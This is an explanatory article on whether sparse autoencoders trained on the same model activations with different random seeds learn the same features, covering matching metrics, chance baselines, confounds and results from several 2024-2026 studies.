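# Do sparse autoencoders find the same features every time they are trained?

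## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why expect two training runs to agree?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs. Training an SAE starts from random numbers, so two people who train the same kind of SAE on the same data can get different sets of directions. If the sets differ a lot, it is unclear whether either one describes the network or is just a product of chance in its training run.

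### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Vision models do the same for patches of an image. An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to interpret an activation is to work out what each neuron responds to.

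Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Someone who sees that one of them is active still doesn't know which of these things was in the input.

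The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so they can't each have their own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small model to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the model kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

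Arrows in a pentagon are not at right angles to each other, so one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Large spaces also have room for many features with little interference, because although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, the number at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

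Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for all its features, and that methods like the SAE can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

### How the autoencoder works

If a layer stores its features as overlapping directions, the task is to recover those directions from the activations alone. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience had studied this problem for decades under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. We have to infer the strengths of thousands of features from only 512 numbers, so infinitely many answers fit. The problem becomes solvable if we assume that only a few features are active at any one time.

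An SAE puts that assumption to work with an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder. For an activation x:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The encoder E is a table of numbers with one row for each unit of the SAE. Multiplying a row by x gives a single number, which is large when x points in the row's direction, and e adds a fixed offset to each of these numbers. The sparsity rule σ then sets nearly all of them to zero. The result is the sparse code z, which lists the units that are active on this input and how strongly. The decoder D has one column per unit, and each column is a direction in the space of activations. The SAE scales each active unit's column by that unit's strength, then adds the scaled columns and a constant d to get x̂, its reconstruction of x.

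Training adjusts E, e, D and d over a huge number of activations to lower the loss. The main term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Some variants add a penalty S(z) on activity in the sparse code, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher sets.

These networks can be large, though they are smaller than the models they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used up to 16 million units for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Very few units are active at once. In the main experiments of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), an SAE for the older model GPT-2 has 16,384 units, of which 64 are active on any one token.

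The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative numbers to zero and adds a penalty on the total activity, which pushes weak units down to zero. The same penalty also shrinks the units that ought to be active, so their strengths come out too low.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses the number of active units directly.
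- A JumpReLU SAE gives each unit its own learned threshold and leaves any value above the threshold unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, who brought this rule to SAEs, trained it with a penalty on how many units are active rather than on their total strength.

Under any of these rules, an SAE of a given size generally reconstructs less accurately when it uses fewer active units. The loss also doesn't measure whether the units are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active unit per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own direction, but nobody would learn anything from it. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the network computes with.

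### Latents and features

A latent is one unit of the SAE, made up of an encoder row and its decoder column. The decoder columns together form the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents. A feature is the thing in the activations that a latent is taken to represent. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the latent and what it represents, which causes confusion when comparing two SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses separate terms because two SAEs can share a feature, but each has its own latents.

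Beyond that, there is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, as a property of the input that people can understand, or as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last definition, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Under that definition, features should recur across networks, since a property that appeared in one large network but not in the next would hardly qualify.

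### What a second run changes

A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the number the formula starts from, so the same seed gives the same numbers. In SAE training, the seed mainly sets the initial weights, which are the values in E and D before any learning. It can also set the order of the training data, but Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order. They also kept the network under study, the layer, the number of latents and the sparsity rule the same, so only the initial weights differed.

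Initial weights matter because training makes small corrections to whatever weights the SAE currently has. Two runs that start with different weights can end with different weights, even with identical data. Starting with the same weights can make SAEs more alike, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Google DeepMind used a single seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helps explain why other researchers matched latents so well between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

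Some differences between two runs don't matter. Shuffling the rows of a trained SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way changes neither its features nor its reconstruction of any input. In one pair of runs by Paulo and Belrose, latent 1817 of one SAE and latent 66 of the other point in almost the same direction, and both respond to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". Comparing latents by number would have missed this match, so any fair comparison has to find each latent's counterpart first. Scale is also arbitrary. Halving a latent's strength while doubling the length of its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so researchers usually fix every column at length one.

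Retraining the SAE is a different experiment from retraining the network it is trained on. Bricken and colleagues retrained the network, training two small language models, A and B, from different seeds. They then trained an SAE on each and looked for features that appeared in both. Directions in A have no fixed relation to directions in B, so they compared the latents by when they were active on the same roughly 41 million tokens of text. A latent for Arabic script in A had a counterpart in B with a correlation of 0.91. Across all the latents in A's dictionary, the median correlation with the best match in B was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the networks' own neurons.

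That is encouraging evidence that networks trained alike come to represent similar things. Poor matches are harder to interpret. As Bricken and colleagues say, a latent without a good counterpart might reflect a real difference between the two networks, or it might mean that the SAEs divided up similar material differently. Retraining only the SAE rules out the first explanation, because the network and its activations stay the same. Any remaining disagreement comes from how the training procedure decomposes those activations.

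### Why agreement seemed likely

If a layer represents a definite set of features, and SAEs are reasonably good at finding them, then two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the expectation that SAEs trained on the same layer should converge towards similar features. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be unlimited in size, and that smaller dictionaries would represent roughly the same features more coarsely. But Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on whether networks are built out of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

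The larger reason to care is a hope about safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model. With a complete list, researchers could check that no feature serves, say, deliberate deception. That would support a claim about everything the model might do, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) tied the idea to claims such as "a model will never lie", but called it vague and highly speculative.

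The hope requires more than useful features. As Paulo and Belrose point out, it seems to presuppose that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can uncover it. If a second run finds a genuine feature that the first run missed, then the first list was incomplete, and checking every item on it established less than it appeared to.

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, spelled out the assumption in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith considers the weak claim, that networks represent many things as directions, well supported. The complete catalogue requires the strong claim that directions account for the whole computation and that each has a meaning a person can understand in isolation. Smith doubts that the world divides so neatly into concepts. "Dog", for example, could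 be one concept or a bundle of breeds. Similarly, a network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, while a large enough SAE might learn nine features, one for each combination. Smith thinks SAEs could still be useful if the strong claim fails, but a plan to list every feature would be hard to justify.

Less ambitious work also depends on some agreement between training runs. Researchers use latents to steer a model's behaviour, remove unwanted knowledge, or test what happens when a feature is switched off. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that if instability is severe, the results of this work may be artefacts of the seed.

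The disagreement is large in some settings. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on the model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. One possible explanation is that the activations have a correct decomposition, but the training or the design of the SAE prevents a run from finding it, and different starting weights lead to different mistakes. The other is that the activations have several decompositions that are about equally sparse and accurate, and the seed determines which one a run finds. In that case, finding one rather than another isn't a mistake, just as a position on a map can be given in terms of north and east or of north-east and north-west.

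When a single feature fails to reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues similarly ask whether its direction is absent from the new dictionary or whether the new dictionary covers the same region of activation space with different directions. The answer may differ between features, and it affects what to do next. Researchers can improve a faulty method until the runs agree, but if several decompositions are equally good, more training will not single one out unless researchers add a rule for choosing.

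## How is it decided that two runs found the same feature?

To match latents between two SAEs, researchers need a score for how similar two latents are, a rule for pairing them, and usually a cutoff above which a pair counts as the same feature. Researchers make these choices differently, so the same two SAEs can look more or less alike.

The most common score is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, a and b:

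cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It takes little compute because it requires only the weights of the two SAEs and no new text or images.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The simplest pairing rule gives each latent in SAE A its nearest neighbour in SAE B, meaning the latent with the highest cosine. If that cosine reaches the cutoff, usually 0.7, the latent counts as shared. The average over all n latents of A is the mean nearest-neighbour cosine, which many papers call mean max cosine similarity:

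(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this measure to a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey and coauthors, who used it to compare learned dictionaries with known features and with dictionaries of other sizes.

Under this rule, several latents in A can have the same partner in B. One-to-one matching instead uses each latent once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. There are too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a time that grows with the cube of the number of latents. For two dictionaries of 65,536 latents, the matching took Song and colleagues a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

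A small example shows how the rules can differ. Suppose each SAE has three latents, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

The nearest neighbours of A1, A2 and A3 have cosines of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.72. All three pass the cutoff of 0.7, and their mean is 0.82. But B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, which leaves A2 with B3, at a cosine of only 0.15. With this matching, two of the three latents count as shared, and the mean cosine is 0.61.

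Nearest-neighbour matching also gives different results depending on which SAE you start from. If you start from B, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.72 and 0.25, so only two latents pass and the mean is 0.64. Some researchers therefore average over both directions. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) averages over all six ordered pairs of three seeds when comparing crosscoders, which are SAE variants that cover several layers or models at once.

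On real SAEs of equal size, the choice of pairing rule makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction was essentially unchanged when they replaced one-to-one matching with nearest neighbours. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the latents matched under either rule were matched under both (an intersection over union of 0.978). This makes sense because two latents in one SAE can share a close partner in the other only if they point in similar directions themselves. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found almost no near-duplicates within the dictionaries it studied.

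### Using the encoder as well

The rules above ignore the encoder rows, which determine when latents are active. Each row usually starts training aligned with its latent's decoder direction, but the two can drift apart. To be conservative, Paulo and Belrose compute one matching from the decoders and another from the encoders:

P maximises Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎)

Q maximises Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, e′ᵩ₍ᵢ₎), where φ is the pairing Q

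A latent counts as shared only if P and Q both match it to the same latent in the other run and both cosines are at least 0.7. In the example above, A1 would not count as shared if the encoder matching paired it with B2, even if its decoder direction were identical to B1's.

Paulo and Belrose tested this on two SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The average similarity was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they disagreed, so agreement is itself a sign that two features are similar. But with an average of 0.72, many of the agreeing pairs must be near or below the 0.7 cutoff, so moving the cutoff a little could noticeably change the fraction of features counted as shared.

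The results of these rules are easy to confuse, so a reader who sees "70% agreement" needs to know which rule was used. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three results side by side: the mean nearest-neighbour cosine, the fraction of latents whose nearest-neighbour cosine exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that passes Paulo and Belrose's rule. If both fractions use the same latents and cosines, the second can't be higher than the first, because Paulo and Belrose's rule adds further conditions.

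### PW-MCC

Song and colleagues propose a single score for a whole dictionary, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For dictionaries A and B with n latents each, it is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching π:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) maxπ Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, bπ₍ᵢ₎)|

With more than two runs, the score is the average over all pairs of runs. The measure needs no arbitrary cutoff, but it hides how agreement is spread across the latents. A PW-MCC of 0.6 could mean that every latent has a counterpart at 0.6, or that half the latents have perfect counterparts and the other half have counterparts at 0.2. In the second case the dictionary would contain many features worth relying on, while in the first it might contain none.

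The absolute value is questionable for most SAEs because it treats a latent and its exact opposite as a perfect match. Latents in ReLU and TopK SAEs normally can't have negative strengths, so opposite directions aren't interchangeable. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that trained dictionaries often contain both a direction and something close to its opposite. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign for SAEs and drops it only for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary.

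To check that PW-MCC measures something useful, Song and colleagues made artificial data from 16 known features in eight dimensions. They trained SAEs from five seeds and compared the dictionaries with each other, using PW-MCC, and with the true features. When the SAE had as many latents as there were true features, the two scores followed the same trend during training and ended at similar values. When they gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, its agreement with the true features was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77, because there were several good candidate latents and different runs learned different ones. PW-MCC can therefore be fairly low even when every run has found the true features.

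### Reappearance probability

The scores so far compare two SAEs at a time. To find out which individual features are reliable, Gerasimov and colleagues train many SAEs, choose one as an anchor, and count how often each of its latents has a match in the others:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a latent at cosine ≥ 0.7 to aᵢ) / N

Here N is the number of other runs, 95 in their main experiment, and p̂ estimates the chance that a new run would find the feature again. They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable feature reappears in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most four.

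Few researchers have the resources to train 96 SAEs. Lim and colleagues train three in their main experiments and call a feature stable if it has a match in both of the other SAEs. A feature with a 70% chance of reappearing in each of the others would pass that test about half the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but would fall far short of Gerasimov and colleagues' standard. The two studies' percentages of "stable" features are therefore not directly comparable.

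Averaging p̂ over all the anchor's latents gives the average fraction of latents that the anchor shares with another run under nearest-neighbour matching, which connects this measure to the earlier ones. A feature that the anchor missed has no p̂, even if most of the other runs found it. Gerasimov and colleagues repeat the calculation with five different anchors, which shows how much the overall distribution of p̂ depends on the choice of anchor.

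### Agreement of sparse codes

Two SAEs can have nearly the same directions but activate them on different inputs. This matters to anyone who uses latents to explain a particular output, because the explanation depends on which latents were active.

Nelson and colleagues measure this directly. They match the two dictionaries one to one, relabel the latents of the second SAE accordingly, and run both SAEs on the same activations. If S and S′ are the sets of active latents, the overlap is

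|S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

They also measure the distance between the two sparse codes, which takes into account how strongly each latent is active. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.813, but the overlap of active latents was only 0.398. Each SAE had 40 active latents per token, so about 23 were shared. Two random sets of 40 from a dictionary of 4,096 would share fewer than one on average, so the codes agree far more than chance would predict. Even so, the two runs would give substantially different lists of active latents for a given token.

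Some of this comes from latents with poor counterparts, since a latent is unlikely to be active at the same times as a poor match. But Nelson and colleagues also prove that identical dictionaries don't guarantee identical codes. A dictionary has many more directions than dimensions, so different small sets of directions can add up to almost the same activation. They construct a case in which a second encoder uses the same dictionary and reconstructs just as accurately, but activates different latents on some inputs.

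Latents whose directions match closely also tend to have similar activity. For the stable features in Lim and colleagues' SAEs, the median correlation between a latent's activation strengths across tokens and those of its closest counterpart was 0.90. For the second-closest latent it was 0.03 or less, so the nearest neighbour by direction was usually also the best match by activity. In vision models, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matches latents by their average activity on each of 50,000 images instead of by their decoder directions. Both approaches ranked the training methods identically, so comparisons between training methods may not depend much on how latents are matched.

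### Agreement of effects

Latents that are active together could still have different effects on the network's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracts one latent's contribution from the activations at a layer, runs the remaining layers, and records how the output changes. This is called ablation. Li then does the same with the latent's one-to-one match from another seed and compares the two changes, δ and δ′, over a set of images:

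ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. When Li shuffled the partners among trained latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the matched pairs didn't pass just because the test was easy.

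In these settings, no pair passed unless both its encoder and decoder cosines were above 0.7. But many pairs above 0.7 failed, including 208 of 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. The reason becomes clear from the size of the mismatch at the layer itself, before the later layers run. Li shows that it is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever r is, this can't fall below 1 − (cρ)². A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a mismatch of at least 0.51, even if both latents are active on exactly the same tokens. Getting it down to 0.25 requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. Li found that a cutoff of 0.25 on this mismatch predicted the result of the full test correctly for about 99% of pairs, so the usual cutoff of 0.7 is too loose for anyone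 who wants to swap one latent for the other.

Li tested whether pairs fail because a single latent in one SAE corresponds to several in the other. When Li replaced the matched latent with a combination of up to eight latents from the second SAE, hardly any more pairs passed. In the setting with the most passes, the number rose from 1,790 to 1,795.

Other researchers are moving towards tests of this kind. Gerasimov and colleagues describe an anonymous 2026 benchmark of methods for matching latents across seeds. The methods include cosine matching and optimal transport, which can spread one latent's match over several partners. The benchmark evaluates the matches by ablation and by substituting one latent for another. A good match doesn't guarantee that a latent matters. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports toy experiments with known features in which some latents matched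 a true feature with a cosine of almost exactly 1 but had no causal effect. These latents accounted for 9% of the recovered features in an excellent SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

### The random baseline

Whether an average cosine of 0.3 is better than chance depends on the number of dimensions, d. If we rotate the space so that a fixed direction lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and for large d it follows a bell curve with that standard deviation.

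Nearest-neighbour matching picks the best of n such cosines. The chance that one of them exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2), so the largest of n should lie near the point where n × e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives √(2 ln n), and multiplying by the standard deviation gives

best random cosine ≈ √(2 ln n / d)

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the estimated baseline is about 0.16. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and the true average is closer to 0.14. Doubling the size of the dictionary only raises the estimate from 0.159 to 0.165. The number of dimensions matters much more. In 128 dimensions, the same dictionary would have an estimated baseline of 0.39.

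Chance matches are not a concern at a cutoff of 0.7 in 768 dimensions, because the cosine between two random directions would have to be more than 19 standard deviations from zero to reach it. Lim and colleagues confirmed this by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which keeps the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match at 0.7. Chance similarity can still raise an average score, because every latent adds its best cosine to the average, whether or not it has a real counterpart.

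Two studies from 2026 report scores against such a baseline. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives a more exact version that comes within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. For a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. For Pythia-410M it was 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. These multiples are hard to compare across models because the maximum possible multiple depends on the baseline. The arithmetic model's baseline is about 0.30, so perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times random, while the wider activations of Pythia-410M allow a much higher maximum. Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 would avoid this problem, and would turn the 0.73 into 0.61.

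*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each measure with its own random baseline, because one-to-one matching of random dictionaries gives lower cosines than picking the nearest neighbour. In runs with little compute, dictionaries from different seeds scored within 1.5% of chance even though their reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving. The study also treats pairs of seeds as dependent, because nine SAEs give 36 pairs but come from only nine training runs. Treating the pairs as 36 separate experiments would overstate the certainty of the result.

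The chance baseline also affects how to interpret Song and colleagues' test on artificial data. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 at recovering the true features, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. But the data had only eight dimensions, where the nearest of 16 random directions to a given direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68. One-to-one matching would lower that average somewhat, so 0.63 is not far from chance, and the ReLU SAEs may have recovered very little.

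Random directions are a fairly weak baseline, however. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, and two SAEs could both reflect this without finding any of the same features. For a stricter comparison, Li trained SAEs on random data with the same means and correlations as the real activations. In the two settings where Li tried this, only one of 5,120 pairs passed the ablation test.

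### What distorts the scores

A cosine cutoff of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and the theory gives no reason to prefer it to other values. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs on several types of SAE. Stricter cutoffs reduced the share of stable features for every type but didn't change how the types ranked. Comparisons between SAEs are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

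A latent is dead if it no longer activates on any input. Training to reduce reconstruction error then stops updating it, so its direction barely changes unless training includes a way to revive it. Dead latents look like disagreements between runs with different initial weights, but if the runs share their initial weights, dead latents can match almost perfectly without having learned anything. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with 256 active latents per token, 69% of the dictionary was dead. Only 3.4% of all latents were stable, compared with about 16% of those that were active at all. Dead latents may also help explain why Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than ReLU SAEs while Song and colleagues found the opposite.

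If a layer's activations all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, directions that point towards them will have high cosines with each other regardless of what they represent. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations into clusters and measured the average cosine between the cluster centres. It was 0.36 for a language model and 0.30 for a vision model, and fell to about zero in both once they subtracted the mean activation. This offset from the origin mainly inflates scores for SAEs whose directions stay close to the mean activation.

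Like Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues kept the data and its order the same across runs. Lim and colleagues think this probably made their dictionaries easier to match. Independent retraining would normally change both the initial weights and the data order, so these studies may overstate how closely independently trained SAEs agree. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) separates the two sources of randomness by training six SAEs with different initial weights, plus a pair with the same initial weights but different data orders.

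Two runs can appear to agree because they started from the same place. Gemma Scope's single seed is one example of this problem, and archetypal SAEs are another. This 2025 design builds each decoder direction from cluster centres of the activations. Different runs begin with the same centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same kind of shared start, the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.57 to 0.93 on a vision model and from 0.80 to 0.89 on Pythia-160M. Most of the apparent gain in agreement from archetypal SAEs therefore came from the shared start.

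Brzozowski and Chung recommend tracking the distance between two dictionaries throughout training. If runs start far apart and end up close, the data must have led them to similar solutions, whereas a small distance at the end is weak evidence on its own. Agreement can also rise temporarily because of the training method. Some methods reset dead latents so that they can become active again, and in Liu's arithmetic model this raised the mean nearest-neighbour cosine to 0.888 after 10 passes through the data, before it fell below the level of runs without resets. The rise probably happened because resets often point dead latents at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly, and these may be the same inputs in both runs. A researcher who stopped training after 10 passes would have reported high agreement that did not last.

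## How many features do two runs share when only the seed differs?

Early results suggested that two runs find nearly the same features. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small with different seeds. They compared each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other run and concluded that the SAEs had learned similar features. The seed also determined which training text was sampled, so these runs could diverge more than those in most later studies, which keep the text the same.

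Paulo and Belrose summarise Braun and colleagues' result, and one by Patrick Leask and coauthors, as showing that more than 90% of latents are shared. They note that these earlier SAEs used ReLU rather than TopK and had fewer latents than their own. But size doesn't explain Braun and colleagues' result well. Their SAE started with 46,080 latents, about 26,000 of which were still active after training, while Paulo and Belrose's main SAEs had 32,768. The difference between ReLU and TopK is a more plausible reason for the gap.

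Even so, ReLU SAEs don't always agree across seeds. Braun and colleagues also trained some to preserve the network's output instead of the activation, and two seeds gave quite different features. The seeds gave similar features again when the SAEs also had to preserve the activations of later layers.

### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Under their strict rule, which requires both the encoder and the decoder to match, two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

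The matched pairs fell into two groups, one with high cosine similarity and one with low. In one pair from the low group, with a similarity of 0.27, one latent responded to articles and other common words in legal documents, and the other responded to punctuation. So most of the latents counted as unshared are not slightly rotated copies of their partners.

An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported 53% instead of 42%. The post and the paper describe the same model, MLP, dictionary size and amount of training text. Both also report an average cosine of 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agree, and 0.33 for those whose matchings disagree. This suggests that the two percentages come from the same SAEs but were counted differently.

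The paper's rule explicitly requires the two matchings to agree. But EleutherAI had already found that the 0.7 cutoff excluded more than 99% of the latents whose matchings disagreed, so this condition can't account for a drop of 11 percentage points. Perhaps the post applied the cutoff to the average of the encoder and decoder cosines, which it plots, and the paper applied it to each cosine separately, but neither text explains the change. Paulo and Belrose reported 42% in their January 2025 preprint and kept it in the published paper, so it is the figure to use.

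To see whether latents with no counterpart in one run would have one in others, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs and matched all 36 pairs among the nine. For every possible group of two to nine SAEs, they took each SAE in turn as the base and counted its latents that had no counterpart in any other SAE in the group. With two SAEs, 58% of the base's latents had no counterpart. With all nine, about 35% still had none.

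If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, independently of the other runs, the share without any match after eight comparisons would be

0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013

or about 1%. The actual figure is far higher, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. Some turn up in run after run, while others almost never do. The count also seems to level off as runs are added. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve settling above zero fit the data significantly better than one that falls towards zero.

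Training a few more SAEs is therefore unlikely to complete the list of features. If 35% of each dictionary is unique to its run, the nine SAEs together contain about 103,000 latents that appear only once, more than three times the size of a single dictionary. Some of these may have a counterpart in another run that falls just below the cutoff. Others may simply be rare, since a latent with a 10% chance of reappearing in each run would still go unmatched in all eight other runs about 43% of the time.

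(The blog post also contains a figure of 35%, but for latents unmatched after only three runs. The two numbers agree by coincidence, since the post's way of counting found more matches.)

### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, enough to separate rare features from unique ones. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64, trained on a billion tokens of web text. The activations came from layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

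The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two runs shared about three quarters of their features on average. By the 95% and 5% thresholds described earlier, 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% lay in between.

About half the dictionary in these SAEs reappears very reliably, and a smaller group of features is almost entirely specific to its run. The mean doesn't show this split. It would be the same if every feature had a 75% chance of reappearing, but then practically none would pass the test for stability. The split is consistent with the nine-run experiment, although the unreliable group is much smaller here.

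The agreement also depends on what GPT-2 has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of cosine cutoffs. Using the same SAE design and the same text therefore doesn't fully explain the agreement.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Gerasimov and colleagues report 52% stable and 10% unstable features in their comparison of SAE types, but 45% and 8% for the same layer of GPT-2 and the same dictionary size in their broader survey of models and layers. A difference of a few points between two settings is therefore weak evidence that stability differs between them.

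### Comparing the studies

The table shows the main results for TopK SAEs. "Residual" means the residual stream.

| Study | Model and location | Latents | k | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | – | Encoder and decoder cosines ≥ 0.7, same partner | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | – | As above | 30% shared |
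| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual, layer 7 | 16,384 | 64 | Nearest decoder cosine ≥ 0.7 | 75% shared on average; 52% stable in 96 runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, residual, layer 3 | 8,192 | 64, 128, 256 | Nearest decoder cosine ≥ 0.7 in both other runs | 64%, 56%, 3% stable |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual, layer 8 | 16,384 | 20 | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual, layer 12 | 65,536 | 80 | PW-MCC | 0.79 |
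| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 12 | 4,096 | 40 | PW-MCC; overlap of active latents | 0.81; 0.40 |

A PW-MCC of 0.82 doesn't mean that the runs share 82% of their features. Between two of Song and colleagues' Pythia runs, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58. The share above the usual cutoff of 0.7 is at most that 83%, and probably lower.
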